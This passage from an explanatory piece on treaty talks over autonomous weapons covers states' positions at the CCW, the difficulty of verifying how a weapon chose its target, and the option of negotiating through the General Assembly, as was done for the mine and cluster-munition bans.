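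India warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing and has peaceful uses, and said that states face different threats. A rule written around today's cameras and drones might become outdated. But the ICRC's clauses describe what a weapon attacks rather than how it works, so they would apply equally to target-recognition software trained by machine learning and to a simple heat sensor.

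A state facing an attack also has reason to fear that only its opponent will cheat. Investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether a person selected the target, and one software update can add an automatic mode. These problems are a serious objection to any rule that depends on how a weapon chose its target in flight. A ban on weapons sold with a mode for attacking people would be easier to check, because inspectors could test equipment and read manuals, though they could still miss a secret modification. Bangladesh argued at the talks that states accept arms control when it serves their security better than keeping the weapon. On that view, governments should negotiate before more armies depend on these weapons.

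Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, which works by consensus, and negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority can act. Governments avoided the consensus rule in a similar way when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but opposes moving the talks, because the convention brings the main military powers together. The mine ban led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might keep guns that fire at people by themselves off many borders, but it would probably not bind the largest armies developing them.
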